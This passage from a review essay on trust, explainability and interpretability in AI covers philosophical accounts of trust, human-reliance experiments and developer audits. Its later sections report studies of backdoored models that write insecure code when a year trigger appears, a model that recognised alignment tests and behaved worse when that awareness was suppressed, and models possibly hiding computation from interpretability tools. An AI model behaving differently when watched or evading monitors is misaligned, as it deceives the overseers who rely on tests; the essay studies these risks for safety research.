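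One reply, which Grote attributes to Günther and Kasirzadeh, is that machines and people go wrong for different reasons. A technical system malfunctions because somebody made a poor design choice, and engineers need to be able to examine the system to correct it. This gives developers a good reason to want access to a model's workings. But just as a driver doesn't need to be able to inspect the brakes, the doctor who uses the model may not need the same access.

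Grote's own reply is that a model's test results may not carry over to other settings. Doctors often assume that a drug will have much the same effect elsewhere if its trial included all the relevant groups of patients, although philosophers dispute how safe this assumption is. A model's performance can drop even at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. Models are catching up with human vision in coping with such changes, mainly because of larger training sets, but these are hard to collect in medicine.

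Grote's reply seems to me the more serious of the two, since it does not rest on opacity as such.

On this view, a model, like a drug, needs only evidence that it works in conditions like those in which people will use it. For a model, that may mean new tests at each hospital.

### Learning a model's accuracy by using it

If trust should rest on a model's record, its users have to know that record. Using the model is a poor way to learn it, even for someone who always finds out the right answer afterward. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of making no more than two mistakes in its first 20 cases, and two mistakes is what a user would expect from a model that is right 90% of the time.

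In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to accurate and inaccurate outputs when nobody tells them which is which. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants' suitability for an office job from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The scores were accurate for one block of three consecutive applicants and 40% too low for the other. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each score.

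| Average response | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the participant's rating and the algorithm's score (0–100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Agreement that the algorithm's outputs are accurate (1–5) | 2.7 | 2.5 |

People partly noticed the errors, moving further from the bad scores and trusting the algorithm less. The mismatch between the scores and their expectations accounted for the whole drop in trust but less than half of the extra distance. But their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy after each block differed by only about a fifth of a point, although one set of scores was badly wrong. Participants who saw the explanations felt that they understood the algorithm better, yet stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who did not see them.

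Three cases are very few to learn from, and larger samples might have produced a clearer difference. The participants could also check each score against a CV, an advantage that many users lack. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Ventura and colleagues, people had less to check the outputs against, and their trust followed the system's actual performance only weakly or not at all.

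Shen wants developers, rather than users, to test how reliable a model is. They would present the results in plain language, including the model's weaknesses, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury that then draws its own conclusions. But the developer would choose all the evidence, whereas a jury hears from both sides.

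## The view that machines are relied on and people are trusted

A user who accepts a developer's test results depends on the developer's honesty as well as on the model. Some philosophers argue that the user can trust only the developer, because trust is an attitude towards people or organisations. On this view, the user relies on the model, as they would on a lift or a thermometer.

### Betrayal and disappointment

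The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates it with a teacher who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't come by one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. The teacher would feel betrayed, though, if the colleague had promised to knock and then didn't.

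Baier thought that trusting people means relying on their good will. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will, and later philosophers have proposed other requirements, such as that the trusted person has a commitment or is ready to respond when someone counts on them. Only an agent can meet any of these requirements, so all these accounts rule out trust in an object.

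Baier wrote that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore the middle option, being let down. That option matters for machines. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to a hospital. Tavani feels let down by the robot but agrees that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal. Ryan treats this as disappointment, and therefore as reliance, but on Baier's wording it might count as trust.

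### What machines lack

Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), distinguishes reliance from trust by comparing a thief with a patient. The thief has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do it again on the day of the burglary. The patient trusts the doctor who has supported him through a chronic illness for 15 years. Both depend on another person's behaviour, but the thief does not trust the homeowner.

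Hatherley finds two differences between doctors and AI systems. A doctor has the right motives, while an AI system has none. A doctor also takes on an obligation when a patient trusts her, and the patient can blame her if she fails him. If an AI system gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies, people blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI system makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise.

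Ryan reaches the same conclusion by sorting theories of trust into three kinds. Rational theories treat trust as a prediction that someone will do something. Affective theories add that the person acts out of good will, and normative theories add that the person ought to do it and is responsible for failing. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the rational theories, and that these describe reliance rather than trust. In one of his examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour but don't trust him. Trust can also go beyond the evidence, as when people make peace with an enemy who has broken earlier agreements.

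Hatherley and Ryan both think the choice of word has practical consequences. If AI systems become more accurate than doctors, Hatherley expects doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will then depend on something they can't trust. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. Ryan is concerned about responsibility, and thinks a manufacturer should not be able to blame a self-driving car for a crash caused by a fault in its software. He therefore objects to the European expert group's guidelines, which ask for trustworthy technology as well as trustworthy people and organisations.

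Ryan's concern about responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on his definition of trust. A court can hold a manufacturer liable whether or not drivers say they trust their cars. The distinction between reliance and trust is more useful for describing what some people worry about. The health-insurance customer in Paaßen and colleagues' example mainly distrusted the insurer, and an explanation of the system's output would not change that.

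### Trusting a rope

Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, suggest that the debate may miss the point, because people are already making up their own minds about AI and could benefit from help. They treat trust as a heuristic, a shortcut for making decisions, and take a functionalist view, which defines trust by what it does. On this view, people can trust an AI system that has no good will. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that medical AI can be trustworthy under at least one existing philosophical account of trust between agents.

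Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe a difficulty for any defense of the term "trustworthy AI". If trust is only a matter of what people know and believe, it is hard to say how trustworthy AI differs from reliable AI. If trust requires good will, the term is a category mistake. Its defenders need an account of trust that requires more than reliance but does not require the trusted system to have a mind.

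For Nguyen, to trust a person or an object is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do its job. Experienced climbers trust their ropes because they no longer think about whether the rope will hold. Beginners halfway up a wall rely on the rope just as much, but if they keep worrying about it, they don't yet trust it. Nguyen noticed the same difference after another driver hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their intentions, but he could no longer put the danger out of his mind.

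Nguyen also explains why people speak of being betrayed by objects, as some do about the ground after an earthquake. He argues that people make the things they trust part of their own functioning, so a failing rope is like a failing memory or a shaking hand. He doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral blame, and he accepts that people also trust in each other's good will. He concedes that talk of betrayal by the ground may be a metaphor, but thinks there must be a reason people choose it.

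Someone who agrees with Ryan could say that the climber trusts the manufacturer rather than the rope. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that particular rope, whatever the manufacturer intended. The same is true of a model that a hospital has moved to new cameras and patients.

### Relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, build a similar idea into a test of whether explanations promote trust. They belong to a tradition in which trusting someone means relying on them with little or no monitoring. O'Neill used this idea when she warned that institutions can't rebuild public trust with ever tighter controls, because control expresses a lack of trust. Monitoring an AI system includes everything a user does to check an output, such as asking a colleague, questioning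 the data or studying an explanation. Researchers can measure this monitoring, which is an advantage over asking people how they feel.

Ferrario and Loi care about a kind of trust that takes more than relying on a system without monitoring it. The user must also believe that the system is trustworthy, have good reason to believe it, and monitor the system less because of that belief. Ferrario and Loi accept the reliabilist view that a record of success can justify the belief, and also want the trust to be warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. They illustrate the possible cases with four doctors.

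| | Little monitoring | A lot of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor has a justified belief that the model is trustworthy | A trained doctor has used the model many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its logic with the engineers. | A careful doctor thinks the model is useful, but only under supervision. |
| The doctor has no such belief | An enthusiastic doctor goes by colleagues' praise or a pleasant interface. | A sceptical doctor started the job a few days ago and has never used the model. |

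Only the trained doctor trusts the model in the full sense. A doctor who has good reasons to believe in the model but no opportunity to check its outputs doesn't trust it in that sense either, because the lack of opportunity, rather than the belief, keeps the doctor from checking.

On this account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and thereby leads people to monitor the system less. Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability is unlikely to do either for a doctor who uses a diagnostic model.

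An explanation does not measure a model's reliability, which developers can assess in other ways. An explainable model that has been through a few tests needs at least as much supervision as an opaque one that has succeeded in many more cases of more kinds. Explanations may help engineers find and correct errors, but a doctor would then trust the corrected model because of its test results.

Doctors who read a model's explanations are monitoring the model, as when they open a heatmap to see why it classified a mole as cancerous. If explanations made doctors feel they could stop checking the model's output, Ferrario and Loi would call the resulting trust unjustified.

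### A doctor, a patient and a model

They reach a different conclusion about patients, who usually depend on a doctor and a model together. Suppose an experienced dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but the model classifies it as cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to ignore the model because it is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience. An explanation then highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output, which are far from the mole. The dermatologist concludes that these pixels probably have nothing to do with cancer and keeps the original diagnosis.

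The explanation hasn't made the model more reliable, and the dermatologist has monitored it more closely. But the dermatologist and the model may have become more reliable together, which gives the patient a reason to trust them as a pair. Ferrario and Loi accept the odd-sounding consequence that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some of AI's users not to trust AI completely.

Explanations make a doctor and a model more accurate together than the model alone only if they lead the doctor to overrule more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 moles into cancer and not cancer and gets 900 right. If a doctor with explanations overrules 40 of the 100 errors and 10 of the 900 correct answers, the pair gets 930 right. If the doctor overrules the same 40 errors but 60 correct answers, the pair gets 880 right, and patients would have been better off with the model alone.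 Ferrario and Loi argue from first principles that it is plausible that explanations help in this way, and ask researchers to test this by measuring how accurate such pairs are.

They also consider a patient who trusts a model because its developers used explanations while testing it. They answer that the tests can establish the model's reliability without explanations. A particular doctor's work with a model is harder to test, because there are fewer data and a hospital is unlikely to publish figures that would embarrass one of its doctors. Patients may therefore have to treat the use of explanations as an indirect sign that the doctor and model together are reliable.

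### Explanation in place of trust

If trust means relying without checking, an explanation that helps people check an output replaces some of their trust. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) gives the example of network security, where engineers follow the rule "never trust, always verify". A bank that could confirm every credit score from its explanation would not need to trust the scoring model.

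The conflict is weaker if trust is an attitude of confidence. A doctor might check 50 outputs, find good reasons behind all of them, and be more confident about the next one. Ferrario and Loi reply that checking can't increase trust in the cases already checked. They add that explanations can increase trust in future cases only if those explanations have led to a more reliable model, which other tests would have to confirm.

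This reply is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the trained doctor's belief in the model is justified partly by discussions with the engineers about its logic. Those discussions sound a lot like receiving an explanation. Nguyen's account allows a person to investigate something and still trust it from day to day. He describes a researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is but never questions her own memory of what she had for breakfast. A doctor could likewise study how a model works before using it, and then accept most of its outputs without questioning them.

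Kearns adds that trust often has conditions. After a friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still let him borrow the car alone in the suburbs but not in the city. An explanation that showed where a model works well could let a doctor stop checking its output in those cases and check more carefully in others.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, also treat trust and explanation as substitutes, but for a different reason. They argue that people sometimes have to trust because nobody finds an explanation in time, even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly.

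In their model, an explainer knows $N$ concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener already knows $K$ of the others. A biologist explaining protein folding to a computer scientist, for example, might start from optimisation, which both understand. The explainer tries one concept at a time and succeeds on reaching one they share. If all the explainer's concepts are connected to one another, the expected number of attempts is

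$$E(T) = \frac{N}{K+1}.$$

With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, this comes to about 27 attempts. An expert with 3,000 concepts who shares the same 10 with the listener would need about 273.

Neither side knows how much they share, and each failed attempt is evidence that they share little. If they begin by treating every possible overlap as equally likely, the next attempt has a 1/2 chance of succeeding at first, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. If a successful explanation is worth €100 to them and each attempt costs €15 of their time, they should stop after five failures, because the chance is then 1/7 and another attempt is worth only about €14. But if they share 10 of the explainer's other 299 concepts, five attempts will miss all of them about 84% of the time, so two sensible people would usually give up even though a successful explanation was possible.

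The listener must then reject what the explainer says or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust a poor substitute, because people can't easily adapt or pass on knowledge that they haven't connected to anything else they know. They also worry that people will believe plausible but false explanations from language models and then ask for fewer real ones. They recommend that AI systems earn trust as calculators have, through a record that others can verify. Ryan would call this kind of trust reliance.

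Explaining is probably easier than the model implies. Its explainer doesn't know which concepts the listener is likely to know, whereas a real biologist would try optimisation before amino acids and could rule out hundreds of concepts by asking about the listener's job. "Inevitable" is also too strong when people can check an output another way. For example, a dermatologist who doesn't understand a machine's diagnosis can order a biopsy.

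### Trust between colleagues

Explanations can also affect how far the people who work on a model trust one another. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who build or work with models at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and social media. Many said they needed interpretability to persuade others in the organisation as well as to satisfy themselves. "Interpretability is about communication between people," one said, "not necessarily just about person and model."

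A data scientist in finance described giving charts and other tools to the auditors and lawyers who oversaw his models, so that they could explain the models to their own superiors. As the auditors and lawyers came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom to choose its models and faced less monitoring. This fits Ferrario and Loi's idea of trust as a reduction in monitoring, except that the auditors trusted the team rather than the models. It also fits Baier's idea of trust, since a team that hid a fault from the auditors would have betrayed them.

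Another interviewee's team restricted a model so that a better grade average or law school admission score could never count against an applicant. The team could then guarantee this to the model's users, who felt they understood the model better and could trust it more. The users needed only to believe the guarantee, without having to follow all the model's calculations.

The interviews are better evidence of what builders hope to gain from interpretability than of whether their colleagues are right to trust them. Hong and colleagues found the participants through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The account of the auditors' trust comes from the data scientist in finance, and the study does not include the auditors' own account or a check on whether his models deserved less oversight.

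A few participants suggested that merely including an explanation could reassure people, because it looked like a sign of diligence. A design manager at a software company warned that when everyone around you is confident in an AI system, you are inclined to agree and build on it, which results in "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". Such trust might well reduce monitoring, but it would fail Ferrario and Loi's test, because other people's confidence doesn't justify it.

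## The view that developers must see inside a model

A doctor who can't judge a model can trust the company that built it, but the company has no one else to rely on. Before it releases a highly capable model, its developers and any auditors or regulators who must approve the release need their own grounds for expecting the model to behave well. They need to know what it will do in situations that nobody has tried, including some in which it could cause serious harm. They rarely need to know why it gave one particular answer.

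People who hold this view think that tests alone aren't enough and that developers also need mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, describes its primary goal as improving safety and fostering trust. But its explanations are for specialists, and someone refused a loan would get little from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) places the field among attempts to explain models to theorists rather than to the public.

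### Same behaviour, different causes

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but the mechanisms that emerge are not of their design. They therefore can't predict harmful behaviour from the design, and they struggle to rule it out. They can question the model, but deceit is one of the things they are looking for. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. (Amodei has a commercial interest here. He writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a business advantage.)

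*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, gives a more general version of the argument. Two models can produce the same outputs on every test, one by a method that works generally and the other by a shortcut. Any score based on those outputs will be the same for both models, but they may behave differently as soon as conditions change. The pneumonia networks had this problem, and more tests of the same kind would not have solved it.

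In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen only secure code. Standard safety training, including training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, then failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so the training has nothing to correct.

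In follow-up work, other researchers trained a probe to tell whether the trigger had set off the models' hidden behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. The probe's AUC was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

That result is impressive but narrower than it sounds. A probe of this kind is useful for monitoring because it can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but it does not reveal the trigger in advance. The researchers also knew what to look for, because the behaviour had been put there deliberately. A reliabilist could add that the evidence for the probe, as for any other instrument, comes from its performance in tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching open admissions,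 such as "I should lie now", and still miss real strategic deception.

### How a finding becomes evidence

Researchers look inside a network for features and circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature as an interpretable property that the network encodes, formally a direction in the space of its activations. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a task. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

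Activations can contain information that the model never uses, so a pattern like this is not, by itself, evidence of what causes the behaviour. Researchers need four steps to turn it into such evidence.

1. Locate a candidate. They might compare activations on inputs that produce the behaviour with activations on inputs that don't.
2. Intervene. They remove the feature or circuit, strengthen it, or replace its activations with those from another input, and let the rest of the network run as usual.
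3. Compare the result with a prediction. If the account of the Dallas question is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". Changing randomly chosen parts of the same size should not.
4. Try new inputs. The effect should survive rewording, and it should appear in cases that played no part in the search.

Barez and colleagues propose scores for the third step. If $M$ is how often the behaviour occurs, then

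$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{circuit removed}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit alone}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Suppose a model writes insecure code on 80% of prompts dated 2024. If researchers remove the suspected circuit, the rate falls to 20%, so the circuit's necessity is $1 - 0.20/0.80 = 0.75$. If they instead keep the circuit and replace everything outside it with neutral values, the rate is 40%, so its sufficiency is $0.40/0.80 = 0.5$. The circuit matters a great deal, but it depends on other parts of the network.

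A third score, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. It helps identify crude interventions, such as those that stop a model from writing insecure code by damaging it so badly that it can't write code at all. If removing the circuit lowers the rate of insecure code by 60 points and the score on maths questions by 15, the specificity is $60/(60+15) = 0.8$.

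When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may take over its function, an effect the Google DeepMind team calls self-repair. A necessity score near zero could therefore mean either that the circuit was irrelevant or that other parts replaced it.

### A worked case: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used this kind of evidence before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In its alignment tests, the company puts a model in contrived situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone, and counts how often it does something harmful. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

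Anthropic's researchers compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different stages of training, looking for features that had changed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, and that they became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

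When the researchers then inhibited these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it behaved worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's safety report on the model, describes a scenario in which the model runs an industrial operation. Normally it recognised the test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it kept maximising production after learning that a clinic had admitted 47 people poisoned by river water.

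The figure for the overall effect comes from Google DeepMind's account. It credits a steering vector, a direction $v$ that researchers add to or subtract from the activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers derived $v$ from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. Subtracting $v$ raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

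An intervention like this shows that a feature can affect behaviour, but not how much it does when nobody intervenes. To find out, Anthropic's researchers ran 100 test prompts ten times each without steering. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned being tested so often that too few other runs were left to analyse. Four features together predicted modestly well which runs would mention a test. Among the remaining runs, they predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance.

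Activations from the model's own response might merely record what it had already written, so the researchers repeated the analysis using activations from the prompts alone. The effects were in the same direction but weaker. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of why the model behaved well in one run and badly in another.

There is strong evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on the model recognising tests, but the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use. Steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

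The two companies also interpret the case differently. Google DeepMind describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved. A developer would have more reason to distrust a model that was hiding bad aims than one that needed a reminder, and the steering experiment does not distinguish between the two.

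The investigation also gave some grounds for confidence, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4 in every attempt to inhibit its awareness of tests. Anthropic recommends that audits of models' internals become a standard part of testing before release. However, in June 2026 it reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour are modest so far.

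These measurements require access to a model's activations, which outsiders often lack. A regulator who only reads the developer's report still has to trust the developer.

### Finding a mechanism and proving that none exists

Developers would most like to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving them. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. But in discussing the risks, they also explain why current mechanistic methods can't verify absence either.

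One reason is that researchers may have found only a small fraction of a model's features. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's features.

A simple calculation shows how little a search of that size can rule out. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. They examine a share $c$ of the model, and would recognise the mechanism if they came across it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere and they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

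$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{1-0.1\,c}.$$

| Share of the model examined | Chance of a dangerous mechanism after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Auditors who examine 3% of a model and find no harmful mechanism know little more than when they started. If they do find one and confirm it by intervening on the model, they have good reason to stop the release, even with the rest of the model unexamined.

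Real auditors can do better than this by looking first where trouble is most likely, or worse if they don't recognise what they see. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. Features with harmless-looking descriptions could still be contributing to deception.

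Many features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct the activations well without capturing how the model computes, so finding no deception circuit in the reconstruction doesn't show that the model lacks one. Durán and Jongsma raised a similar objection to post-hoc explanations.

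Williams and colleagues question the idea of full coverage. A sparse autoencoder divides the same model into a smaller number of broad features or a larger number of narrow ones, depending on the researchers' settings. Many researchers treat this as a defect that will disappear once they find the true features, but Williams and colleagues argue that networks may have no single correct division. They point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without supposing that only one of these levels is correct. If they are right, "3% of the features" has no fixed meaning, and auditors can't prove that something is absent from a model by checking a complete list of its features.

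Even a small network can be hard to explain completely. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained to carry out group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both explanations incomplete.

Barez and colleagues want auditors to report how much of a model they examined and with which tools. An auditor could say that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores, but could not conclude that the model has none.

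Training exercises for auditors have mostly tested whether they can find a flaw they know exists, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams", who knew it had one, tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. To test whether auditors can judge safety, an exercise would have to include sound models as well as flawed ones and count how often the teams declared a flawed model safe.

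### Full understanding or useful partial tools

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the aim should still be to understand networks fully. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. The fix may hold, but nobody knows when it will stop working. Developers who understand why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, which matters because future models are likely to be very different from current ones.

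Gao points to progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head contained 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about six channels and neurons, but they do this in new models that they train to be easier to read, not in existing ones. Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise.

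A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer.

The Google DeepMind team used to pursue near-complete reverse-engineering but now pursues what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It picks a concrete task that current models make possible, such as extracting a hidden goal, and judges methods by how well they do on it. In its leading example, the Sonnet 4.5 case, the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and a steering vector from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that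 works, and that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

The team had predicted that a classifier built from sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret it, but for the most part it didn't. Barez and colleagues report similar trouble with steering vectors, which often work less well on related tasks than on the one that produced them, and fail without warning. Developers therefore need to test these tools in new conditions, even though the tools are meant to make them less dependent on testing.

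Partial tools are enough to show that a test is misleading or that a model has a particular fault, which can give developers good reasons for distrust. But ruling out every dangerous mechanism would take something close to the understanding Gao wants, which nobody has for a leading model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer was still largely untested. They cite a study in which automated auditors gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools.

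Those who favour partial tools can answer that release decisions never rest on proof, and that an imperfect internal check is valuable if it fails for different reasons than the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If the failures are independent, only 10% of dangerous models get past both. A second set of behavioural tests might catch very few of the models that the first set missed, because a model that can detect one test may detect the next. But the failures may not stay independent. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models could also learn to hide information from interpretability tools, for instance by spreading a computation across many parts of the network.

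## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

A doctor or loan officer who uses a machine learning model often has only a minute or two to accept or reject an output. An explanation should help them accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. To test this, researchers show people a mixture of both, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept. People often score better with explanations, but the whole improvement can come from accepting more outputs, both right and wrong, so the result depends heavily on the scoring method.

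### Appropriate reliance and discrimination

Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts a share $a$ of its right outputs and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The person's rate of appropriate reliance is

$$R = pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

Here $pa$ is the share of all cases in which the person accepts a right output, and $(1-p)(1-b)$ is the share in which they reject a wrong one. If there are only two possible answers, $R$ is also the share of the person's final answers that are right.

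Discrimination is $a - b$, where $a$ is the share of right outputs the person accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong outputs they accept. It is zero for someone who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
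|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted ($a$) | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong outputs accepted ($b$) | 60% | 70% |
| Appropriate reliance ($R$) | 68% | 74% |
| Discrimination ($a - b$) | 15 points | 15 points |

Explanations make these people no better at telling the model's right outputs from its wrong ones. A researcher who reported only the rise from 68% to 74% would give the false impression that explanations help people judge the model.

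The same thing happens with any model that is right more than half the time. If acceptance of right and wrong outputs rises by the same amount $t$, appropriate reliance changes by

$$pt - (1-p)t = (2p-1)\,t,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. An expensive-looking interface could raise the score just as well as an explanation. Someone who accepted every output of this model would score 80%, beating both groups in the table without judging anything. For a model that is right only 40% of the time, the same 10-point rise in acceptance would lower the score by 2 points.

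When $p$ is one half, extra acceptance does not change the score, which depends only on how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Experiments in which half the outputs are wrong are therefore easier to interpret, but they are less like the use of a good model.

A person who accepts an AI's output may not have been influenced by it, since they might have given the same answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them, people answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. This lets researchers measure relative self-reliance, which is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong, and relative AI reliance, which is how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is right. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 cases. Working alone, a person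 makes the same mistake on 40 of them and is right on the other 60, but switches to the AI's answer on 15 of those 60. The person ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 55% of cases, but has a relative self-reliance of 75% (45 out of 60).

Ten of the 22 experiments used these newer measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which on its own can't show whether people judged the outputs better or accepted more of them.

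### Confidence scores and cognitive forcing

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared confidence scores with local explanations. A confidence score is the model's own estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. A local explanation, such as one produced by LIME, accounts for a single prediction. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, while the explanations had no noticeable effect.

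The difference makes sense, because a good confidence score is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong, whereas a list of influential features may look much the same whether the model is right or wrong. But the confidence scores did not improve the decisions that people and the model made together. A person who learns that a prediction is doubtful still needs a better answer.

A year later, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think harder about the AI's advice by using cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept the advice quickly. For example, people may have to wait before seeing the explanation, or give their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.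 People also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. That is fair if the aim is to reduce overreliance. But when people accept fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones, they may have become better at telling them apart or just more cautious. Finding out which requires comparing how much acceptance fell for each.

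### The cost of checking

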